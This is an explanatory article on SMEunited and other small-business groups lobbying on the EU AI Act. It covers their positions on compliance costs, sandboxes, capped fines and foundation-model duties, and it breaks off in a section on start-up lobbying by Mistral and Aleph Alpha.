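# SMEunited and Small-Business Lobbying on the EU AI Act

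## What SMEunited is and how the AI Act reaches small firms

SMEunited is the Brussels association that represents crafts and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in European Union lawmaking. Most of its members are national federations, so a baker in Vienna or a plumber in Turin belongs to it indirectly, through a chamber or confederation at home. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to firms of every size. Since 2020, SMEunited and several other small-business groups have tried to change its requirements for small firms.

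Legally, an SME is a firm with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A microenterprise has fewer than 10 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. Linked companies count towards these limits, so a ten-person subsidiary of a large group does not qualify. A newer category, the small mid-cap, covers firms that are too large to be SMEs but have fewer than 750 staff and stay under certain financial limits.

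The law itself took shape over six years:

- February 2020: the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, publishes a White Paper on AI and invites comments.
- April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- December 2023: the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, reach a political deal on the text.
- August 2024: the Act enters into force, with most duties due to start later.
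- June 2026: the EU adopts the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and delays its high-risk rules. The two lead members of Parliament had presented the outcome of the third round of talks on 7 May, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles.

### From UEAPME to SMEunited

The association dates from 1980 and for most of its life used its French acronym, UEAPME. Its general assembly chose the name SMEunited on 7 November 2018. UEAPME (2018) said it wanted to give small businesses "more visibility and a more powerful voice". Davide Galli of Italy, who succeeded Petri Salminen of Finland, is president for 2026–2027 (Ara, *Antoni Cañete, re-elected vice-president of European SMEs*, 2025). Véronique Willems is secretary general.

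SMEunited is also a recognised European social partner. The Commission must consult such bodies before it proposes social legislation, and they can negotiate EU-wide agreements with the trade unions. UEAPME got this status after losing a lawsuit. In the mid-1990s UNICE, the main employers' confederation and now BusinessEurope, negotiated an agreement on parental leave with the unions and the public employers, but UEAPME was not included in the talks. UEAPME challenged the directive that turned the agreement into law. The European Court of First Instance dismissed the case in June 1998, finding that UNICE represented small firms well enough. Although an appeal looked likely, the two bodies reached a cooperation agreement that November, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working life. UNICE would consult UEAPME before taking public positions for the employers, and UEAPME would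 join the preparatory meetings and the plenary sessions with the unions.

The duty to consult social partners such as SMEunited covers social policy, but the EU passed the AI Act mainly as single-market law. SMEunited therefore had no guaranteed role and had to lobby as any trade association does.

### Whom it represents

Published membership figures vary widely. In 2018 UEAPME counted around 70 member organisations, with more than 12 million enterprises and around 55 million employees. In August 2025 SMEunited (2025) reported around 65 member organisations from over 30 countries and said it spoke for 25.8 million SMEs with almost 88.7 million staff. The 25.8 million figure is roughly the total number of SMEs, which the European Commission (2025) put at 26.1 million, so the increase since 2018 does not reflect a doubling of membership. SMEunited has since used the Commission's figure in its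 own letters.

Eurofound's *Representativeness of the social partners in European cross-industry social dialogue* (2023) gives a much lower count, covering only national, cross-industry federations inside the EU. SMEunited had 36 of these, none from Czechia or Slovakia, with about 7.4 million member companies between them. Those companies make up around a third of all EU companies but employ only a little over 15% of the workforce, with data missing for five countries. BusinessEurope's members had fewer companies, about 6 million, but these employed a third of the workforce. The 7.4 million includes all 663,534 companies in Austria, because membership of the country's economic chamber is compulsory.

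By the same count, 14 of the 36 federations also represent companies with more than 250 employees, and seven represent multinationals. Spain's Cepyme, whose president became a vice-president of SMEunited in December 2025, also belongs indirectly to BusinessEurope through the Spanish employers' confederation CEOE. SMEunited therefore has documented ties to larger business through its membership, but these are not evidence that large companies pay for its work on AI.

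### How a position reaches the lawmakers

Only national federations from EU countries vote in SMEunited's bodies. Associate members, such as European federations of single trades and national federations from outside the EU, have no vote. Most national federations decide their own positions by majority. Committees in Brussels then work on each subject with a small secretariat. LobbyFacts' *SMEunited aisbl (SMEunited)*, a copy of the association's entry in the EU Transparency Register from about 2021, lists 15 full-time-equivalent lobbyists, though LobbyFacts warns that the number may be too high.

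For example, SMEunited's Enterprise Policy Committee discussed what the small mid-cap category would mean for small firms. The association then took the position, in its February 2026 policy paper *The SME Relief Package*, that the category can help a firm grow but that the EU should not pay for it out of resources meant for SMEs.

An interest group can present its position at several points in lawmaking. Before proposing a law, the European Commission consults the public, as it did on the White Paper in 2020. It also keeps standing panels, and lists Willems in the stakeholder group of its Fit for Future Platform, which advises on simplifying existing law. SMEunited's board also met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in May 2026. Afterwards, Galli complained in EUbusiness' *SMEunited discusses SME friendly policy with President von der Leyen* that firms with fewer than 10 staff make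 up 94% of European companies "yet we are still treated as exemptions".

In the Parliament, associations meet the members in charge of a file and send them draft amendments, which only members can table. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, did this on the AI Act. According to its *Artificial Intelligence*, the alliance submitted amendments on supervised testing schemes, contract clauses and participation in standard-setting. It also gathered support from 60 companies and business associations for an open letter, which it presented to the members in charge of the file. The proposals came out of months of work in its AI focus group, according to *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators*.

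The Council is harder to lobby from Brussels, but national federations can press their own ministers. The trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text, are the hardest to influence. In its February 2026 paper, SMEunited asks negotiators always to check whether the final text includes SME-friendly provisions, and to assess the impact of any substantial change to the Commission's proposal. Both steps would give small firms some protection in negotiations that their associations cannot attend.

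The AI Act has been one of dozens of policy files for SMEunited. On 5 February 2026 Galli and Willems wrote to the presidents of the Commission, the European Council and the Parliament, with a copy to the heads of state and government. SMEunited's *Informal EU leaders' retreat on European Competitiveness* (2026) covers labour law, energy prices, online platforms, procurement and finance. AI appears in it once, in a sentence about fair access to data, infrastructure and cloud services.

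### The other small-business associations

Several bodies with similar names lobbied on the same law, and their positions are not interchangeable.

- The European DIGITAL SME Alliance consists mainly of national IT associations, such as Germany's BITMi and Bulgaria's BASSCOM, although European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Members & Partners* also includes the Italian craft confederation CNA. It is itself a member of SMEunited and a founding member of Small Business Standards, which represents SMEs in technical standard-setting, as stated in European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Partnerships*. It nonetheless publishes its own positions.
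- Eurochambres is the association of chambers of commerce. It unites over 20 million companies by the count in DIHK's *Eurochambres*, a page of the German chambers' umbrella body, and large firms are among them. Aranea, Demougin and colleagues (2021), in *Handbook of European Employers’ Organisations*, recorded 45 members, 32 staff and a lobbying budget of €1,465,000. Austria's economic chamber belongs to both Eurochambres and SMEunited.
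- The European Small Business Alliance presents itself as an independent voice for entrepreneurs. It issued its own briefing on the law, European Small Business Alliance's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).
- ACT | The App Association speaks for app developers and makers of connected devices. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of its funding came from Apple, which matters when it argues on behalf of small developers.
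- SME Europe is easy to confuse with SMEunited. Transparency International EU's *SME Europe meetings* (2025) includes a meeting on the AI Act in September 2022 with Axel Voss, then one of the members of Parliament negotiating it. That meeting belongs to SME Europe's record and not to SMEunited's.

These groups also join coalitions with much larger companies. Eurochambres signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) on the AI amendments together with the European Round Table for Industry and the pharmaceutical federation EFPIA. Leaders on the employers' side also keep in touch. EESC's *Transparency*, a meeting log from the EU's advisory Economic and Social Committee, lists a December 2025 meeting where Willems and the heads of BusinessEurope, Eurochambres and two other associations exchanged priorities.

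### One piece of software, two small firms

The AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk systems subject to heavy duties. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit scoring, or if it is a safety-relevant part of certain regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Some other systems carry only a transparency duty. A chatbot, for example, must make clear that it is a machine. A program that predicts how many rolls a bakery will need has none of these duties. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have separate rules.

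A firm's obligations also depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional activity.

For example, a 12-person company might sell software that ranks job applicants, and a bakery with eight employees might subscribe to it to find counter staff. Hiring is on the Annex III list, so the software is high-risk, and the software company is its provider. The company must manage the system's risks throughout its life, examine the training data for gaps and bias, and write detailed technical documentation. It must design the software so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it, test its accuracy and security, and run a quality-management system. It must then complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of recruitment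 software do this assessment themselves. Afterward, the company must register the system in an EU database and keep monitoring it once customers are using it.

The bakery is a deployer and has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls, and report serious problems. It must also tell applicants that it is using AI to help decide about them. The 2026 amendment postponed these high-risk duties for both firms but kept the basic division of duties between them.

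If the software only converted CVs into a common format, its maker could argue that it performs a narrow procedural task and is not high-risk. The maker cannot argue this if the software ranks people by their personal characteristics, because the Act treats any Annex III system that profiles individuals as high-risk. The bakery can also unintentionally become a provider if it resells the software under its own name. The same probably applies if it sets up a general chatbot, not offered as a hiring tool, to rank applicants, because a user who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider.

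Most craft firms are in the bakery's position, if the Act reaches them at all. The trade federations affiliated to SMEunited come from construction, hairdressing, food and transport, where firms buy their software. Many of these firms do not use AI yet. In SMEunited's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), Salminen cited a Commission figure showing that 12.6% of SMEs used it. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's members are much more likely to build and sell AI, so its first worry about the 2021 proposal, in *European AI Act*, was that conformity assessment would be complex and costly. Accountants may have both kinds of firm as clients. Accountancy Europe (2025) warned them that their clients and their own practices might develop or deploy AI.

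Much of a provider's compliance cost is fixed. Documenting a hiring tool takes about as much work whether the provider has 12 employees or 1,200. If the documentation costs €60,000, a hypothetical figure, that is €5,000 per employee at the small company and €50 at the large one. The large company can also spread the cost over more customers, and it probably already has a lawyer and a quality-management system. The software company with 12 employees is also too big to be a microenterprise, so it doesn't qualify for any relief reserved for microenterprises.

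Not every government accepted that the law would affect small firms more than others. In *AI Act*, the Irish Department of Enterprise's test of the law's effect on SMEs, officials ticked "No" when asked whether the impact on SMEs was likely to be more substantial than on other companies. A ticked box is weak evidence, and the answer covers SMEs as a whole. It could be right about the average SME, which is a deployer or uses no AI, and still be wrong about the 12-person provider.

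## Compliance costs, lighter duties and regulatory sandboxes

The most direct way to help a firm like the 12-person software company is to lighten its legal duties. Small-business associations began arguing for this in 2020, before the Commission had drafted the law. A search turned up no SMEunited paper on either the 2020 White Paper or the April 2021 proposal, though one may exist, so the early demands described here come from other associations.

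### What the associations asked for

Costs were not yet the main subject in 2020. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the Commission, analysed 408 position papers on the White Paper and found that up to 84% did not mention costs. Businesses that commented on the definition of AI mostly found it too broad. At least three SMEs and 11 business associations were sceptical of a voluntary quality label for AI, partly because of the cost, while most of the large companies that mentioned the label liked it. These numbers are very small, but they are consistent with fixed costs being a larger burden for small firms.

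The European DIGITAL SME Alliance sent its own response. In *Here's how the European Union can make AI work for SMEs*, the alliance named access to data and financing as the main obstacles for small AI developers. It wanted a clear definition of AI, a clear method for deciding what counts as high-risk, and a study of the effects on small innovators before any law. It also wanted rules that were not open to interpretation and did not require extensive documentation. The alliance suggested that one firm's dominance through advanced AI might count as a high risk, but the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include this.

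Small Business Standards commented on the April 2021 proposal in much more detail in its *SBS reply to the Artificial Intelligence Act consultation* (August 2021). The proposal defined AI partly by a list of techniques, which included statistical methods that banks and insurers had used for decades. A lender's old scoring model could therefore count as a regulated AI system. Small Business Standards wanted the rules to depend on a system's application, regardless of technique. It called the requirement for "error-free" and "complete" data unrealistic, and asked for a shorter high-risk list, limited fines for SMEs and at least 40% of the seats in a planned expert group.

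Small Business Standards wanted stricter rules on deepfakes. The proposal only required people to disclose that a deepfake was artificial, and the organisation found this "completely insufficient" because a firm could hide the notice in its terms and conditions.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance published its paper on the proposal in October 2021. The alliance also objected to the broad definition and the cost of conformity assessment, but it had supplied detailed comments for the August paper, so this is not independent confirmation. Many small developers build on open tools and data, and the alliance added a question about whether someone who puts an algorithm online for everyone would become its legally responsible developer. It also asked how the law would treat a proof of concept, and wanted financial support for SMEs that had to go through an assessment.

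The alliance overstated the burden when it wrote that a high-risk product would have to undergo an assessment "with a public body". An outside body must do the assessment for some products, but the proposal let the providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves. The Commission later stressed this in its answer to the European Parliament's *Parliamentary question* (2024).

Confartigianato, an Italian confederation of craft and small firms that belongs to SMEunited, set out its priorities shortly before the trilogues, choosing point by point between the Parliament and Council texts. It backed Parliament's amendments to keep research and development outside the law until a product reaches the market. It preferred the Council's text on trade secrets because it feared that forced disclosure would discourage small firms from investing in research. It also wanted small firms involved in the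 bodies that would govern the new law, as did the other two associations. Its priorities did not include sandboxes or fines, which the DIGITAL SME Alliance was lobbying hard on.

Several of these complaints match later changes to the text. The definition of AI agreed in December 2023 follows the OECD's, as the legal journal eucrim reported in *Spotlight AI Act*. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance welcomed the agreed definitions as "precise, limited and internationally recognised". Data must now be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible", in wording cited by the law firm CMS. Article 2 exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Credit scoring, however, stayed on the high-risk list, although Small Business Standards had singled it out for removal as common practice.

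### What compliance would cost

Nearly every figure in the debate about costs goes back to the study by Renda and colleagues, a team from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. They listed the tasks that the law would create, estimated the working time for each and put a price on that time. Their model AI system costs about €170,000 to develop. For such a system they arrived at three kinds of cost:

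- Meeting the requirements on training data, records, information, human oversight and accuracy costs about 17% of the investment, or €29,000.
- A conformity assessment costs up to another 13.5%, or €23,000, if an outside body examines the system.
- A quality-management system, the set of written procedures by which a firm controls its own work, costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain.

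The quality system is by far the largest item, but a firm pays for it once and can use it for all its products.

Renda and colleagues left the fees of lawyers and consultants out of their cost estimates. They found legal fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour but could not estimate how many hours a firm would need. Many companies said they would need outside advice on every part of the law, and stakeholders generally agreed that this would hit SMEs hardest. The researchers also mostly left out one-off costs such as initial staff training. Their figures are therefore probably too low for a small firm without a lawyer.

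Small Business Standards disputed a different figure, the €5,000 to €7,000 that, by its account, the Commission's impact assessment gave for conformity assessment and certification. It said this is the typical price of the audit alone, once a firm is fully prepared, and that consultants and staff time cost far more. It offered no total. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, a 2021 paper by Haataja and Bryson, found that the Commission's assessment had left out some of the costs in the study it relied on, which supports the complaint that the official figure was too low.

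A much higher figure made headlines. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) estimated that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller wrote the report for the Center for Data Innovation, part of what Tech Monitor called a "pro-industry US think tank".

CEPS replied in September 2021, in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by the highest estimate of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. But the expensive duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study estimated at 10% of the total. That correction alone would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion. The 17% is also a maximum, for a company that does none of what the law requires until it has to. Most developers already test whether their software is accurate, so only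 part of the cost is new. The study's own estimate of the cost for the whole EU in 2022 was €131 million to €345 million.

CEPS was defending its own work here, but anyone can check its main objection against the text of the proposal. The 10% assumption is less certain, since the Commission expected a share between 5% and 15%, and CEPS accepted that other researchers might challenge the figure. Small Business Standards had made a mistake like Mueller's a month earlier, describing the 17% as a share of the whole AI investment budget.

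The cost for a single firm is often quoted as €300,000 or more. Mueller wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a typical SME that deploys a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS thinks this figure is the sum of €330,000 for a new quality system and €71,400 for a year's maintenance. A firm faces the full amount only if it is a provider, has no quality system, and has costs at the top of the range. The bakery is not a provider, so it would pay none of it.

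Even so, €400,000 would be a large cost for the firms that had to pay it. ISACA's *The Potential Impact of the European Commission's Proposed AI Act on SMEs* applies the figure to a firm with up to 100 employees or €10 million in turnover, no working quality system and a profit margin of 10%. The cost would equal 40% of such a firm's annual profit at €10 million in turnover, and all of it at €4 million.

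The €400,000 figure is therefore badly misleading for the typical SME, but it is a believable worst case for a young software company entering a regulated field for the first time. If the 12-person provider had to build a quality system from scratch at the top price, it would spend €27,500 per employee, excluding legal fees.

The total cost of complying with the Act is still disputed. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, more recently put it at about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. That is almost ten times the top of the study's range for 2022, although companies also invest far more in AI now.

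### Lighter duties in the final Act

The 2024 Act contains several provisions for small firms. Some were already in the Commission's proposal, so the associations cannot take credit for all of them.

| Article | Relief in the 2024 Act | In the 2021 proposal? | Who had asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Simplified technical documentation | No | The European DIGITAL SME Alliance had warned against extensive documentation in 2020 |
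| 57, 58 | At least one sandbox in every country, free for SMEs | Only as an option for governments | The European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted sandboxes to be mandatory |
| 62 | Priority access to sandboxes, lower assessment fees, training and advice | Mostly yes | The European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted financial support for assessments |
| 63 | Simplified quality management for microenterprises | No, only a general rule that the system should suit the firm's size | None of the three associations in this form |
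| 99 | Lower maximum fines for SMEs | No, only an instruction to consider small providers' interests | Small Business Standards and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance |

Article 11 requires the Commission to draw up a simplified documentation form for small and microenterprises, and the authorities must accept it in conformity assessments. The form reduces how much the 12-person company has to write, but the company must still manage its software's risks and examine its training data.

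Article 63 deals with the most expensive item in the cost study, but it helps the fewest firms. It lets microenterprises comply with certain parts of the quality-management duty in a simplified way, provided they do not belong to a larger group. The Council's December 2022 position went further and exempted microenterprises from the duty altogether. Neither version would help the 12-person company, although a new quality system would cost it about as much as it would cost a firm with nine employees. Small Business Standards had instead asked that the law build on existing standards such as ISO 9001, a widely used norm for quality management, which would help firms of any size that already had a certificate.

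The lower fees in Article 62 are also worth less than they seem, because they apply when an outside body assesses a system. Makers of hiring software assess their own systems, so they have no fee to reduce, though a small manufacturer of medical devices might save a substantial amount. Other parts of the article reach more firms. Governments must offer training and a channel for questions, and Austria has already set up an AI service desk, according to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's guide for SMEs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Ireland's Department of Enterprise notes that the Commission must also regularly assess what certification and compliance cost SMEs and work with governments to lower those costs.

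In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the simplified documentation and special treatment in penalties to small mid-caps, which are firms just above the SME size limit.

### How a regulatory sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop and test an AI system under the supervision of the authority that would otherwise only check it afterwards. Financial regulators used sandboxes before the AI Act. In 2021, Small Business Standards was unsure what the term meant. The German version of the proposal used *Reallabor*, or real-world laboratory. Small Business Standards also asked who would be admitted, who would pay for the sandboxes and who would cover the extra effort for SMEs.

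Suppose the 12-person company wants to add a feature that predicts how long an applicant will stay in a job. It applies to its national authority for a place in the sandbox, and as an SME it has priority. The two agree on a plan for what the company will test and how. The company then trains and tests the feature for a limited time with the authority's guidance, and the plan may allow a trial with real employers. Afterwards the company can use the documentation from the sandbox to help show that the product complies with the Act.

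If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it will not face administrative fines for infringing the Act. It remains liable for damage to other people, so an applicant who suffers harm because the feature wrongly marks them down during the trial could seek compensation.

The final Act resolves most of the questions from 2021. Access to the sandboxes is free for SMEs, and the procedures for applying, taking part and leaving must be simple. But two or three of the company's 12 employees would still spend weeks on the plan, the tests and the meetings, and one sandbox per country cannot take every small provider that might want a place.

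artificialintelligenceact.eu cites Britain's financial regulator as evidence that sandboxes can work. Companies that completed its sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment, and authorisation was 40% faster than the regulator's standard time. The investment figure is weak evidence, because a regulator chooses the firms it admits, and promising firms would probably have attracted more money anyway. The faster authorisation is more convincing, but it helps only firms that need approval before they can sell, and makers of hiring software don't. For them, the main benefit would be an early answer from the authority on what the rules mean, which could save some of the legal fees not counted in the cost study.

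Spain, Luxembourg and Lithuania set up AI sandboxes early, but progress elsewhere was slow. Ten months before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply, the DIGITAL SME Alliance's secretary general still listed sandboxes among the tools companies needed but lacked (Toffaletti, in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*).

### Capped fines

The 2021 proposal set fines for companies of up to €30 million or 6% of annual turnover, whichever was higher. For a small firm the limit was always €30 million, because 6% of its turnover was less than that. Small Business Standards and the DIGITAL SME Alliance asked for fines that reflected a firm's size.

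Article 99 of the final Act sets two limits on fines for each type of breach, a fixed amount and a share of worldwide turnover. The maximum fine is the higher of the two for a large company but the lower for an SME. *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (Heaton, 2026) gives the limits as €15 million and 3% for a firm that ignores the transparency duties. The same limits apply to most breaches of the high-risk duties.

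An SME with a turnover of €5 million would pay at most €150,000, because 3% of its turnover is less than the fixed amount of €15 million. If the same firm did not count as an SME, for instance because it belonged to a large group, the maximum would be at least €15 million. The fixed amount is the lower of the two only when turnover exceeds €500 million. Hardly any firm with fewer than 250 staff sells that much, so in practice the percentage determines the maximum fine for an SME.

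These are maximums, and an authority can impose much less. For a company with €5 million in turnover, the maximum is €150,000, which is less than the €193,000 that CEPS gave as the lowest cost of a new quality system, so a cynical owner might risk the fine. But the authorities can also order a product off the market, which would be far worse than the fine for a company that sells only one product.

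## Foundation models and liability: which firm in the supply chain carries the duties

Simpler forms and lower fines leave the duties with the small firm. Lawmakers can also move some of those duties to a larger supplier. This matters most for firms that build on another company's general-purpose AI model, which most people called a foundation model in 2023.

Suppose the 12-person company stops training its own software and instead sends each CV to a large American company's model. It is still the provider of a high-risk system, so it must answer for training data it has never seen. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* lists five duties that such a firm could not meet by itself: checking the source data, completing the technical documentation, making sure the model is accurate and robust, guaranteeing that the model's developer had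 managed risks properly, and guaranteeing that the developer had managed quality properly.

The alliance also argued that one check at the source should cost less than hundreds of checks downstream, because only a handful of companies can train these models while hundreds may build on them. This is convincing for defects in the model itself, but less so for defects that depend on how the model is used. The American company cannot test how well its model ranks shop assistants if it does not know that anyone uses it that way, so some of the work stays with the small firm however lawmakers divide the duties.

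### The dispute of 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for foundation models. Governments in the Council later wanted duties for general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses. In June 2023 Parliament went further and inserted Article 28b, which set duties for foundation models whatever their risk, as Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) recounts. Parliament also wanted to protect small firms from unfair contract terms imposed by larger suppliers.

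That autumn Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, worked towards a tiered approach with stricter rules for the most powerful models. The talks stalled on 10 November when Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter regulation of foundation models, according to Bareis (2023). The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reports that they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct, with no sanctions at first.

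Spain sent the other governments a compromise on 28 November, published as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It would require every developer to evaluate its model, document it and give downstream providers the information they needed to comply with the Act. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The draft put a model in this category if it took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

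Small-business associations disagreed with one another. The DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted binding rules and outside conformity assessments for the largest models. It argued in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* that dominant developers would otherwise shift responsibility for compliance to their customers. It welcomed deregulation for models from start-ups and medium-sized firms, and its president, Oliver Grün, said that lawmakers should regulate only models that dominate the market. The alliance suggested identifying the largest models by their computing power and their numbers of end users and business users, an approach similar to that of EU competition rules for online platforms.

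DIGITALEUROPE and 32 co-signatories, most of them national industry associations, took the opposite side. Their *Joint statement* (2023) backed the governments that wanted to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. They said that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact", and that companies should be able to allocate responsibilities among themselves. They also argued on behalf of small firms, saying that an SME with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market.

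This cost argument does not support the conclusion. Most of that sum would pay for a new quality-management system, which the small firm would need whether or not the model's developer had duties. If the developer had to document less, the small firm's costs could rise. Dividing responsibilities by contract also favours the company with more bargaining power, which is rarely a firm with 50 employees.

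The German AI Association (2023) took a position between the two. It represents more than 400 small firms, start-ups and entrepreneurs, including developers of foundation models and firms that build on them. It rejected tiers based on computing power but wanted a fixed list of minimum duties towards downstream firms. Without documentation, it argued, these firms would face a liability risk "that they cannot adequately manage". Only the richest developers could offer to cover their customers' legal risks, so customers would move to them and away from smaller European developers. This argument, which the DIGITAL SME Alliance's paper does not make, gives small model developers their own reason to accept some rules.

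Some small firms preferred self-regulation. Martin Ragan, co-founder of a Slovak start-up whose chatbot searches contracts, said that an American rival could copy an idea and reach the market while a European firm waited for approval of a new model (Bathke, 2023, *What does the EU's AI Act mean for Europe's SMEs?*).

A search found no SMEunited statement on the dispute. It returned no pages from the association's own website, so one may exist.

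### What the Act requires of model developers

Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023. It kept the two tiers but changed what went into them.

| Text or body | Duties for models in general | Extra duties for the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Binding duties for all foundation models | No separate tier by size |
| Germany, France and Italy | Code of conduct, no sanctions at first | None |
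| Spanish compromise | Evaluation, documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright policy | Risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| DIGITAL SME Alliance | None for smaller developers' models | Binding rules and outside assessment |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Transparency only | None |
| German AI Association | Fixed list of minimum duties for a defined set of developers | None |
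| Adopted Act | Documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright policy | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |

Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties. This includes how to integrate the model, which uses the developer accepts, and the type and source of the training data. The 12-person company can cite this description of the data in its own documentation, but without access to the data it cannot check for itself whether they are biased against some applicants.

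The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the Spanish draft, so it covers more models. But the Act requires evaluation only for these models, while the draft required it for all models. No model needs the outside conformity assessment that the DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted.

The alliance nonetheless welcomed the deal. In *The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI*, it estimated that the threshold probably covered only three companies, all American, and said that firms building on their models would have legal certainty. The estimate was optimistic, because the threshold is based on computation, not company size, so a small European developer that trains a large enough model has the same duties. Developers have also trained much larger models since 2023.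 DIGITALEUROPE complained in *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) that the "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had turned the risk-based approach on its head.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A small firm therefore has a legal basis for requesting information and help from its suppliers, but the Act leaves much of what it gets to negotiation. The Commission's AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms, which the DIGITAL SME Alliance counted as a success. The Act omits Parliament's stronger rule against unfair terms. In March 2026 the German AI Association (KIBV) was still asking lawmakers to stop companies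 from using contracts to shift compliance duties to smaller providers that cannot carry them out (KIBV (2026)).

Under Article 25, if the bakery sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants and so becomes a provider, the chatbot's maker must normally help it comply. The maker is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Under the Spanish draft, a maker that excluded high-risk uses would also have been expected to block them by technical means, such as making the chatbot refuse certain requests. That might have kept the bakery from accidentally taking on a provider's duties.

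Developers of models below the systemic-risk level also do not have to tell downstream firms about serious incidents, as CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, points out. If another customer found that the model marked down applicants with foreign names, the 12-person company might never hear of it. In November 2025 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the AI supply chain.

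### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out the duties of model developers in general terms, and a voluntary code fills in the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including SMEs, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the rules on these models began to apply. The AI Office could enforce the rules a year after that for new models and two years after that for older ones, as Malta's data protection authority explained in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

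A developer that signs the Code can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that signing does not bring a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a firm following the Code complies with the Act. The Spanish draft of 2023 would have provided that presumption for an approved code.

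The Code may give small model developers simpler terms. The first draft made support for SMEs one of its principles, according to DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, and the safety chapter of the final version allows simplified compliance for SMEs and small mid-caps where appropriate. But few small firms train general-purpose models, and fewer still train models that reach the systemic-risk level the safety chapter covers.

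Many more small firms build on someone else's model, and for them the transparency chapter matters more. Developers that sign it promise to answer a downstream provider's request for further necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. If its supplier has signed, the 12-person company gets a deadline it probably could not have negotiated alone.

The associations mostly commented on the burden for developers. ACT | The App Association, which gets much of its funding from Apple, wrote that the third draft of the Code of Practice still sidelined SMEs in practice. Allied for Startups and 12 industry organisations complained of "unnecessary complexity and burdensome requirements" in *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI*. A search found no SMEunited comment on the Code.

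### Start-ups and the interests of large technology companies

Most sides in these debates said they were defending small firms, but critics doubted that all of them were. The DIGITAL SME Alliance drew attention to a letter in which three members of Parliament accused large technology companies of using "shell organisations" to pose as representatives of start-ups and SMEs. The alliance competes with such groups for influence, so it had an interest in spreading the accusation.

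Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, made a related charge about two real start-ups. It argued that France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, together with the large technology companies, had captured the negotiations on foundation models. Its evidence on access is detailed:

- Mistral had 22 employees and was just over two months old when its representatives met the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy.
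- Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs and had called for more regulation while in office.
- Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its lobbying papers said that the law should regulate applications and not models, which became the German government's position.

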